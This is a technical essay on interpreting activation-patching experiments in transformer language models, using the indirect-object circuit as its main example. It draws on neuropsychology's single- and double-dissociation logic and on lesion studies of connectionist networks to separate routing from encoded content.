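# Telling where information flows apart from what is encoded in model internals

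## What a patching experiment measures, and what routing and content mean

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal activation (a vector of numbers computed partway through the network) from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The method is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks do by analyzing their internal computation. Researchers have used it to find where language models retrieve facts and to trace circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a particular task.

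If the output changes, the activation matters, but the change alone doesn't show why. The activation may hold the answer, an intermediate result, or a reference that leads a later part of the network to the answer. It may also just pass along something that an earlier part computed. Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem. Someone who cannot name an object after a brain injury may have lost the knowledge or only lost access to it. For language models, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) observed that earlier circuit studies had established which components matter and how information flows between them, but had paid less attention to what the information is.

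### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The model has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a small feed-forward network (an MLP). Each head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original encoding plus everything that earlier components have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the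 last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

A location is any place where a researcher can read or replace an activation, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token, or the output of one attention head at one token. The vector at a location can carry several pieces of information at once, because different components can write to different subspaces (sets of directions within the vector) without interfering with each other. A patch can replace the whole vector or only one subspace.

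Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. From it the head computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$, and at the position $i$ that receives the information it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output at position $i$ is

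$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j (q_i \cdot k_j).$$

The weights $A_{ij}$, which form the attention pattern, are positive and add up to one. The head takes a weighted sum of value vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps it back into the residual stream. Queries and keys enter this formula only through the weights, which don't depend on the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues conclude that which tokens the head reads from is completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result.

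Suppose a head at the end of a sentence puts a weight of 0.8 on the name "Mary" and 0.1 on each of two occurrences of "John". Its output is then mostly Mary's value vector. A researcher can make it mostly John's either by moving the 0.8 to one of the Johns and leaving the value vectors alone, or by keeping the weights and putting John's value vector in Mary's place. The head's output is nearly the same in both cases. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of tokens that draw heavy attention from many positions, changes attention and values separately in its experiments. One set of interventions replaces the value vector at such a token while preserving the attention pattern, and another removes the attention while preserving the values.

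Routing and content are separate within a single head but not across layers, and most of the difficulty in telling them apart comes from this. A head in layer 9 computes its query from a vector that already contains whatever the heads in layers 0 to 8 have written, so what one head copies through its value vectors can become part of a later head's query.

### Patching, ablation and path patching

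Every patching experiment has a recipient, the input the model runs on during the intervention, and a donor, the input that supplies the replacement activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a factual prompt. The recipient is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the donor is "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the donor and stores its activations, then runs it on the recipient and overwrites the activation at one location with the stored one. Later computation then uses the altered value. The researcher compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an unpatched run, and repeats the procedure for other locations, often for every layer and token position.

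A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of donor determines what the experiment can find. If the donor is an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the experiment finds where the model represents the language of the text. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", it finds the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. The experiment misses components that respond to both prompts in the same way, even if the model depends on them heavily.

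The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the location suffices to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the location. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that the two tests can give different results. If a component C responds only when A and B both have the right value, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in an intact run breaks the behaviour. If C responds when either A or B is right, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone changes nothing.

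An unchanged output after a patch does not show that the relevant information sits elsewhere in the network, although this is a common interpretation and *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to interpretability methods for non-experts, adopts it. If later components respond only when two locations agree on the landmark, patching one of them leaves the answer unchanged even though that location encodes the landmark. A changed output also does not show that the information sits only at the patched location.

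Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resampling uses its output on a randomly chosen text, which makes it a form of patching. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant offset. They preferred the mean over sentences with the same grammar and different names. Using this mean erases whatever varies between the sentences, such as which name a head writes, and preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that it writes a name. Ablation disturbs every function a component serves, so it gives less specific evidence than a patch with a well-chosen donor.

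An ordinary patch also affects every later component that reads from the location. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the effect to one connection, between a sender (an attention head) and a receiver (for example, the query of a later head). It takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the recipient and on the donor, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Fix the output of every attention head at its recipient value, except the sender's, which takes its donor value.
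3. Run the model on the recipient with these outputs fixed, and let the MLPs recompute.
4. During this run, record the value that the receiver would now have.
5. Run the model on the recipient once more, put the recorded value in at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally.

Since the other heads stayed fixed while the change travelled to the receiver, any change in the final output comes from the sender's direct influence on the receiver. This can distinguish circuits that look identical under ordinary patching. For example, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might write to the output itself while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Cutting the direct path from A to the output makes a difference only in the second case.

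### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses the same task in six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

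The usual measure of success here is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Its mean in GPT-2 small is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most for exploratory work. It is continuous, so it captures partial effects, and it ignores components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only determine that a name should come next. However, a patch that damages the model indiscriminately pulls the difference towards zero, which can be mistaken for partial success. The measure also cannot show that the model has switched to a third name.

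The other common measure is the share of cases in which the patched model gives exactly the output that a hypothesis predicts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) use a form of it called interchange intervention accuracy in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They write down a hypothesised algorithm with named variables, change a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activation in the language model, and count how often the two outputs match. This ties the measurement to a definite claim, but a head that contributes a fair amount without changing the top answer scores zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend such all-or-nothing measures more for confirming a hypothesis than for finding one.

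The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which account for most of its behavior. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They read from the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, the repeated name) act at the last token, "to". They read this information mostly from the second "John" and write it into the part of the residual stream from which the name-mover heads compute their queries. Name-mover heads also act at the last token. They read from the names in the sentence and copy whatever name they read into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mainly to "Mary".

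Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads by working backwards from the logits. Path patching from every head directly to the output identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 with a strong positive effect. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. A separate test of their value and output matrices showed that they copy names: the name they read from was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. To explain why they read from the correct name, the researchers patched paths into their queries, which led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four connections at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", which is how the S-inhibition heads got their name. This outline leaves out some complications, including back-up name movers that take over when the regular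 ones are removed.

The evidence for each of these links comes from interventions made while the rest of the model was in its ordinary state. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that a head whose replacement moves the logit difference by 0.5 may contribute a different amount once an earlier head has changed, and that patching one location at a time generally cannot test this. They intervened on both ends of the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They call this result exploratory, but it suggests that the separate measurements can be combined, at least for this link.

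### Passage, content and use

Three questions about a location are easy to confuse: whether information that matters for the answer passes through it (passage), which variable the activation there carries (content), and how later computation uses that variable (use).

Content is the variable whose value an activation carries. In the example sentence, it could be the answer ("Mary"), an intermediate result ("John occurs twice"), or the position of a word. To identify the content, a researcher has to show that the activation varies with that variable and not just with something correlated with it. A location has a routing role if it helps determine which information reaches which later computation.

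In their study of how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, Prakash and colleagues describe a form of routing they call a lookback. A lookback uses two matching codes, an address at an earlier token and a pointer at a later one. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the two match, the head reads from the earlier token and brings back the payload, which is the information stored there next to the address.

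A shelf mark is also information. It could have had a different value, and someone can copy it wrongly or swap it for another. An address or a pointer is likewise encoded content, and a location can route by means of what it encodes. For example, the output of the S-inhibition heads carries information about the repeated name, and the name movers use it to determine where to read. Wang and colleagues describe this as communication by pointers, in which heads share the location of a piece of information instead of copying the information itself. These heads therefore both route and carry content, so a full description has to state what they encode and what it does downstream.

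Value vectors can carry routing information, so a researcher can't separate routing from content by counting everything in queries and keys as routing and everything in value vectors as an answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed a model that takes both images and text a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. Some heads in the middle layers, which they call relay heads, use value vectors to copy a pointer to the right panel from one prompt token to another. When the researchers replaced the values that 16 of these heads read with values from a donor run, the model answered in 87.5% of cases with the letter from the recipient's own image in the panel that the donor's pointer picked out. The pointer is the content that the relay heads copy, and later heads use it to determine where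 in the image to read.

A successful patch on its own settles only the question of passage. Take the example sentence as recipient and, as donor, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on many sentence pairs, copying the outputs of all the S-inhibition heads from donor to recipient. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". By any standard the patch worked, and it is tempting to conclude that the S-inhibition heads contain the answer. Yet at least three accounts predict the same result:

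| What the patched output carries | How later computation uses it | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, "John" | Later layers pass it on to the logits | John |
| The repeated name, "Mary", or its position | Name movers give less weight to "Mary", which leaves "John" | John |
| The position of the remaining name | Name movers give more weight to "John" | John |

He and Wu (2026) write in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that, in networks whose modules exchange messages, cutting the channel shows only that information flows through it. They add that swapping in another message cannot distinguish relaying from computing when both lead to the same answer.

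What tells against the first account in the table is evidence of other kinds. After the swap the name movers read from "John" and copied it, and path patching had already shown that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. The remaining two accounts are harder to separate. Attention weights add up to one, so in a sentence with two candidate names, less weight on one of them tends to mean more on the other. The case for the repeated name comes mainly from further back in the circuit: the S-inhibition heads read mostly from its second occurrence, where the duplicate-token heads have recorded the position of the first. (Wang and colleagues went on to split the output into a token signal and a position signal, with donors built for the purpose.)

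The same gap between effect and content appears in larger models. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Among the components they patched, one head in layer 24 had a notably large total effect on the answer, but hardly any of that effect came from its direct contribution to the logits. The head moves information from the text of the correct option to the last token, where later heads use it in their queries to find and copy the option's letter. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of where models store learned abilities, accordingly treats activation patching as a way to find where information becomes causally effective, and includes routing modules among the things a patch may identify.

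The pattern is common enough to be counted in models that combine vision and language. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines what happens when a picture contradicts what a model has learned, for example about the usual colour of an object. In every model tested, a small set of late heads wrote the colour shown in the picture, placing it among the top 20 predicted tokens in over 80% of examples. Most of the other heads the study identified as causally important almost never did so, but removing them still damaged the behaviour.

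## Stating the claim as a single or double dissociation

When a lesion, an area of damaged brain tissue, ruins performance on a task, neuropsychologists can conclude that the tissue matters for the task, but not that it is specialised for it. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described a pattern of evidence that would support a claim of specialisation, and called it a double dissociation.

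### Teuber's argument

Teuber started from the finding that lesions of both temporal lobes impair visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In *Double Dissociation*, Martin Davies (2010) identifies two questions in Teuber's discussion. The localisation question is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes alone or on other areas as well. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination. A researcher investigates localisation by testing the same task with lesions elsewhere, and dedication by testing other tasks with the same lesion.

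Suppose patients with temporal lesions do badly at telling things apart by sight but perform normally by touch. This single dissociation doesn't establish that the temporal lobes are dedicated to vision because, as Teuber argued, visual discrimination might merely be "more vulnerable to temporal lesions than tactile discrimination". Both tasks could depend on the same tissue, with the visual one needing more of it.

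Teuber took this possibility seriously because of Karl Lashley, who trained rats and then removed parts of their cortex. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that rats that had learned a complex maze ran it much worse after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the lesion was. Rats could still run a simpler maze they had learned after losing up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore produce a clean single dissociation between the two mazes, although nothing suggests they depend on different areas. Monkeys with frontal or parietal damage could likewise still open simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches. Lashley concluded that one area can work at different levels of complexity, and that damage can limit the complex functions without disturbing the simple ones.

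Lashley also found that rats lost the habit of choosing by brightness only when a lesion damaged the area striata, the visual part of the cortex. Destroying this area also abolished the maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of the same size. Blinding trained rats left the maze habit intact, while removing the area abolished it even in rats that had been blind during training, so blindness did not explain the loss. A narrowly localised function can thus share its area with one that depends on the whole cortex. A lesion outside the area striata then harms the maze habit and spares brightness discrimination, but no lesion does the reverse.

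Teuber's remedy was to look for the reverse case, a patient with a lesion somewhere else who does badly by touch and normally by sight. Such a patient's normal performance by sight suggests that visual discrimination does not depend on the tissue at the second site. The poor performance by touch shows that touch discrimination isn't simply harder to disrupt, so its survival after temporal lesions needs another explanation. The conclusion covers only the tasks tested. Teuber had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also serve the discrimination of sound patterns, so the lobes could have been separate from touch without serving only vision.

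A reversed pattern is most informative when the accepted theory implies that it cannot occur. In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, fitted this model. HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, as expected if long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more. The patient KF, studied by Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice, had the opposite problem. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet KF learned new paired associations normally. Shallice later recalled telling Warrington that this was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases favoured models in which some information enters long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that digit tests measure.

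### What the inference assumes

HM and KF are an example of cognitive neuropsychology, which uses patients to study the components of the mind instead of areas of the brain. Its usual definition of a double dissociation drops Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different places. Davies lists three assumptions behind the practice:

- The mind consists of components that work somewhat independently of one another.
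- Damage can impair or delete components but cannot add new ones, and the undamaged ones carry on as before (subtractivity).
- All healthy people have the same components and connections, so that a researcher can treat two patients' injuries as damage to the same system (universality).

The method also requires that some injuries damage one component and leave the others intact. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* states this as a separate assumption.

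In a neural network, universality holds by construction as long as both interventions use the same model. A researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt with no intervention, then with each intervention in turn. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses such reruns to study language disorders, which it imitates by knocking out attention heads. The reruns reproduced the intact and damaged answers for all 54 lesions, and restoring the heads' outputs on the prompt reversed the effects of 53. A study that compares two models needs evidence for universality, because the same head may do different jobs in separately trained networks.

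Davies gives a worked example of how much universality can matter. A brain has two locations, and either one system performs both tasks or each task has its own route. If there is one system, a pair of patients shows a double dissociation with a probability of 0.001. If there are two routes, they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to occupy one location each. If they are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. If they are separated, it is 0.1 for lesions in different places and zero for lesions in the same place. When nothing is known about the lesion sites, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as probable on the two-route theory as on the one-system theory. Learning that the lesions are in different places raises the ratio to 50.5. But if the routes are just as likely to have swapped places between the two patients as not, the ratio stays at 25.5 even when the lesion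 sites are known. The numbers are invented, but the swap is a real worry with patients, and it cannot happen between two runs of one network.

Subtractivity holds only in part. The weights stay fixed during an experiment, so the network cannot relearn a task or grow a new component. It can still compensate, as GPT-2 small does when its regular name movers are removed and the back-up name movers take over. Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate the assumption, because Davies allows patients to make new use of intact components, but it makes the resulting impairment a poor guide to what the removed component did.

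Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difficulty to the way patching works. A patch changes one component and leaves the rest of the network on its original input, so the measured effect depends partly on what the rest is doing. They define this part, the interaction, as the component's effect when the rest runs on one prompt minus its effect when the rest runs on the other. For back-up name movers the interaction is negative, which makes them look unimportant. On the indirect-object task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from a sentence with different names lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by more, which is hard to explain if replacing a head can only lower the logit difference.

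The architecture has separable components that a researcher can replace one at a time, including the attention pattern and the value vectors of a single head, but this doesn't guarantee that each component has its own function. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how a model puts together words that the tokenizer has split, found three heads that carry information forward from a word's first token. Patching one of them closed 17% of the gap between the damaged and the intact result, and patching the other two together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, so a large part of the effect belonged to the group rather than to any single head.

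### What a double dissociation rules out

A short proof shows what the reverse pattern adds. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) give it in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, which is about visual perception without awareness, but the argument applies to any two measures. Suppose a theory explains both measures, $C$ and $D$, by a single underlying quantity $p$, such as the amount of intact tissue:

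$$C = f(p), \qquad D = g(p),$$

where neither $f$ nor $g$ ever falls as $p$ rises. Now compare two conditions, 1 and 2, and suppose that $C$ is higher in condition 2 while $D$ is lower:

$$C_1 < C_2, \qquad D_1 > D_2.$$

Because $f$ never falls as $p$ rises, $C$ can be higher in condition 2 only if $p_2 > p_1$. By the same reasoning, $D$ can be lower only if $p_2 < p_1$. These cannot both be true, so the theory is false.

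A single dissociation doesn't lead to this contradiction. If $C$ rises and $D$ stays the same, $g$ may be flat between $p_1$ and $p_2$. In Lashley's mazes, for example, $C$ is the complex maze, $D$ is the simple one and $p$ is the amount of remaining cortex. A researcher could rule out this explanation by showing that $D$ responds to every change in $p$, but Schmidt and Biafora think real measurements can hardly ever meet this requirement.

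The proof compares the two conditions on each task separately. Showing that each patient is better at a different task is not enough. Suppose one patient scores 90 by touch and 60 by sight, and another scores 40 by touch and 50 by sight. The second patient is worse at both tasks, so heavier damage to a single system could account for all four scores. Shallice pointed this out, and Davies therefore treats the crossing between patients, where each outperforms the other on one task, as the crucial part of the definition.

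Even with a proper crossing, the proof excludes only theories in which both measures depend monotonically on one quantity. In the experiment on GPT-2 small, replacing more heads did less harm, so the effect of damage on a network need not be monotonic. The proof also does not establish that each task has its own part of the system. The tasks may share most of their components, or they may use all the same components to different degrees.

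Teuber called double dissociation "needed for conclusive proof", which makes it sound stronger than it is. By 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had written of its "logical insufficiency", and he later described the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Davies agrees, and regards the argument as ordinary inference to the best explanation, in which a double dissociation shifts support from one theory to another.

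### The two-by-two table for patching

A patch replaces something in the model rather than removing it as a lesion does, so a researcher can record which answer the model gives after a patch as well as whether it fails.

For example, an attention head might retrieve an object from a description. In the recipient prompt, the red box holds a coin, the blue box holds a key, and the question is about the red box. In the donor prompt, the red box holds a ring, the blue box holds a lamp, and the question is about the blue box. The prompts align token for token, so the boxes appear in the same positions. Without a patch, the model answers "coin" to the recipient prompt and "lamp" to the donor prompt.

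There are two interventions to compare. One replaces where the head reads, by giving it the donor's attention pattern and leaving the recipient's value vectors in place. The head then reads from the blue box in the recipient, and the answer should be "key", which follows the donor's address. The other replaces what the head copies, by giving it the donor's value vectors and keeping the recipient's pattern. Now it reads the donor's version of the red box, and the answer should be "ring", which follows the donor's content. (Making both replacements should give "lamp", but so would copying a finished answer from the donor.)

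A head that looks up the object and copies it should produce this table:

| Intervention | Answer follows the donor's address ("key") | Answer follows the donor's content ("ring") |
|---|---|---|
| Replace where the head reads | Rises | No change |
| Replace what the head copies | No change | Rises |

A single dissociation requires both cells of one row and an unpatched run for comparison. The results must show that one intervention changes one outcome and leaves the other unchanged. A double dissociation requires all four cells, and a different intervention must have the larger effect in each column. The model must favour "key" more when the researcher replaces where the head reads than when the researcher replaces what it copies, and the reverse must hold for "ring".

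Studies often report a single column, which compares two interventions on one outcome. This corresponds to Teuber's localisation question and is not a dissociation in this sense. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, for instance, patching the value vectors accounted for almost the whole effect, while patching queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) replaced attention weights alone, value vectors alone, and both together, in a model whose answer was worse because of conflicting information. Replacing the values again accounted for most of the repair. But the study scored all three replacements on the same margin, so the comparison shows which replacement repairs that margin, but not whether replacing the attention weights changed the answer in some other way.

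Other experiments fill only one cell, sometimes thoroughly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions and had the model report the position. Forcing a few heads to read at another position made that position the most frequent answer in all three models tested. This is good evidence that the answer follows the position those heads read, but the experiment did not swap the content. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) patches an earlier layer, records how the attention patterns of certain later heads change, and copies the changed patterns into an untouched run. It also repeats the patch while holding those patterns fixed. The patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but both tests concern only where the heads read.

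A "no change" cell counts as evidence only if the donor and the recipient differ in whatever the patch might transfer. Gandikota and colleagues had their model match a requested shape against an image, then replaced the value vectors in the heads that do the matching with those from another image. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. The value vectors did carry the location of a panel, but that location was the same in both images.

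Counting answers is also a problem because the model gives only one at a time. If a patch produces "key" in 90% of cases, "ring" can't exceed 10%, whatever happened to its logit. The low rate for "ring" may then reflect competition between the answers, and the proof does not apply to measures that cannot rise together. It is safer to subtract the logit of the original answer, "coin", from the logits of "key" and "ring" and record both differences. A patch that only weakens "coin" raises both, so a crossing is evidence of a more specific effect than general disruption.

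### Two sites or two roles at one location

Teuber's patients had lesions in two different places, and some findings about networks have the same form. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, early heads redirect the flow of information and late heads write the decision, so a researcher can remove either group and leave the other. (The early heads don't all work by moving attention. In PaliGemma, one of the models, the change was in the representations that the heads read.)

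Questions about routing often concern a single head that both selects a token and copies from it. Ablating the head removes both roles, so it cannot separate them. Patching the whole residual stream at the token the head reads from can also mix the two, because it changes what the head copies and, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, may change how much attention the token receives. Freezing the attention weights at their values in the recipient run leaves only the effect through the value vectors.

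A head's pattern and values are separable by construction, so arithmetic alone can make its output follow the address under one intervention and the content under the other. That result is weak evidence about what the model has learned. The table therefore has to record the model's answer, which depends on how later layers use the output. The entries would be different for the relay heads that Gandikota and colleagues found, which copy a pointer, because replacing what they copy makes the answer follow the donor's address.

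## Why a double dissociation can appear without separate parts

A proper double dissociation excludes theories in which both tasks depend on a single quantity and neither improves as that quantity falls. It leaves many other theories open, including some without a separate part for each task. Much of the evidence for this comes from connectionist networks, the small neural networks that psychologists have trained since the 1980s as models of abilities such as reading aloud. Removing units or connections from such a network is similar to ablating parts of a language model.

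### When one subject is better at both tasks

Suppose two patients take two tests and score as follows:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 65% | 95% |
| Patient B | 60% | 20% |

A and B seem to have opposite deficits, but A outscores B on both tests, so B may simply have more of the same damage. Let $p$ be the proportion of some resource, such as intact tissue, that a patient has left, and suppose the scores in percent depend on it like this:

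$$\text{Task I} = 56 + 10p, \qquad \text{Task II} = 150p - 40,$$

where Task II scores stop at 0 and 100. Setting $p = 0.9$ gives A's two scores, and $p = 0.4$ gives B's. An uninjured person would get only 66% on Task I, so A's lower score there reflects a hard test and almost no impairment. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts: apparent dissociations that arise because two tasks draw differently on one shared resource.

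The mistake is to compare one patient's scores on two different tests. If the examiner makes Task I harder, so that everyone scores 45 points lower, A gets 20% and B gets 15%. Both patients now do better on Task II, so the opposite deficits disappear even though neither patient has changed. Comparing the two patients on the same test avoids this problem, because they stay in the same order when the test gets harder.

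So the scores have to cross between subjects as well as between tasks, with each patient outscoring the other on one task. If B had scored 80% on Task I, they would have crossed this way, and the monotonicity proof would rule out a single resource. A normal score on each patient's better task isn't enough because, as Davies points out, the difference between the patients on one of the tasks can still be too small to count.

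In a patching study, A and B are two interventions on one model. If ablating one set of heads leaves the model with A's scores and ablating another set leaves it with B's, the second ablation may just do more damage overall. A researcher can check this by varying the strength of each intervention, for example by mixing the two activations:

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h_{\text{recipient}} + t\,h_{\text{donor}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

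Plotting one outcome against the other for many values of $t$ gives a curve for each intervention. If a single quantity drives both outcomes and each rises with it, the points from both interventions lie on one rising curve, apart from noise. Two clearly different curves therefore rule out a single resource of this kind. Psychologists call this method state-trace analysis, and Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, examined how it works on a connectionist network.

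### Tasks that share almost everything

Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they share everything except two tiny components. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) illustrates this with a scientist who knows nothing about the anatomy of digestion and has to infer it from what people can eat. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The scientist might wrongly conclude that separate systems digest the two foods. Damage to one component in one person and to the other component in another produces a double dissociation in the same way. The dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme, so its size doesn't show how much the tasks share.

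Davies has a reply to this version of the argument. If each task has some component that the other lacks, then the double dissociation has correctly detected separate components. The scientist's error was to infer separate systems. Chater's other example is harder to answer. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter each get blisters from practising too much. The javelin thrower can still put the shot and the shot-putter can still throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Yet both events use the whole hand, and practically the whole body. No part belongs to one event alone, and the parts only matter to different degrees. (Chater adds a case in which the parts matter equally, but each task has a different back-up.)

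In a patching study, a pair of selective heads is therefore not enough to support a claim about two circuits. The researcher should measure every head's effect on both outcomes and report how much the two sets of important heads overlap. If twenty heads matter for both outcomes and one more matters for each outcome alone, the finding concerns only those two heads. The researcher should also report effect sizes. A head that moves one outcome by 2.0 logits and the other by 0.4 affects both, but a threshold of 0.5 would make it look as though it affected only one.

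### Two kinds of damage in a reading network

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes the best-known network with this property. The network learned to read 40 words by mapping their spelling to their meaning. Signals pass from the spelling units through a hidden layer to the meaning units, where they produce an approximate meaning. A set of "clean-up" units then exchanges signals with the meaning units, which shifts the approximation towards the exact meaning of a known word.

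Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden layer severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more. Real patients show both patterns. PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Each patient read a different kind of word better, and read that kind better than the other patient did, so a single shared resource can't explain the scores.

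Every word uses all of the network's connections, but concrete words have more features of meaning, so training makes the clean-up units pull more strongly towards them. The network can therefore get a concrete word right after a poor first guess, but clean-up failure affects concrete words more than abstract ones, which depend more on a good first guess. Davies calls these complementary resource artefacts, where both tasks use the same two components and partial damage to either component hurts the task that relies on it more. The monotonicity proof doesn't apply, because the scores now depend on two quantities.

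The location of the damage matters less than this account suggests. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, although each pathway mostly produced one. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that has no hidden layer. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at one of two sites. Damage between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

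Their criterion compares the two kinds of word within each copy, and that comparison is misleading for patients A and B. Losing the same share of connections may harm one copy more than another, so some of these reversals could be resource artefacts. Even so, a researcher who damaged each site once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either network. In a language model, the equivalent precaution is to patch many random subsets of the heads or dimensions at each site and count how often each pattern appears.

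### Dissociations as the tails of a distribution

Plaut's network has two pathways that do somewhat different work. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) used a network without separate pathways. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units to turn English nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses, both regular (house, houses) and irregular (mouse, mice). They then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections.

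The amount of damage was always the same, but the effects varied widely. Most lesions did moderate harm to regular verbs, a few did almost none, and a few did severe harm, so the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Scores on the other kinds of word varied in the same way, and scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated. Some lesions therefore spared regular verbs and severely impaired irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compare this with what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most head injuries are unremarkable and the patients described in journals come from the tails of the distribution.

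Part of the spread arises because the intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun it then lost lowered its score by five percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also damaged the network at the point in training when it made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive then. Some lesions raised a score above the intact network's, which couldn't happen if damage only caused loss.

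A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, shows how rare the extremes can be. They made 13,720 random lesions to a similar network, each removing 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, an intact ability kept at least 95% of its original performance and an impaired one kept at most half. On this definition, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the opposite. The probability that two lesions picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore

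$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}.$$

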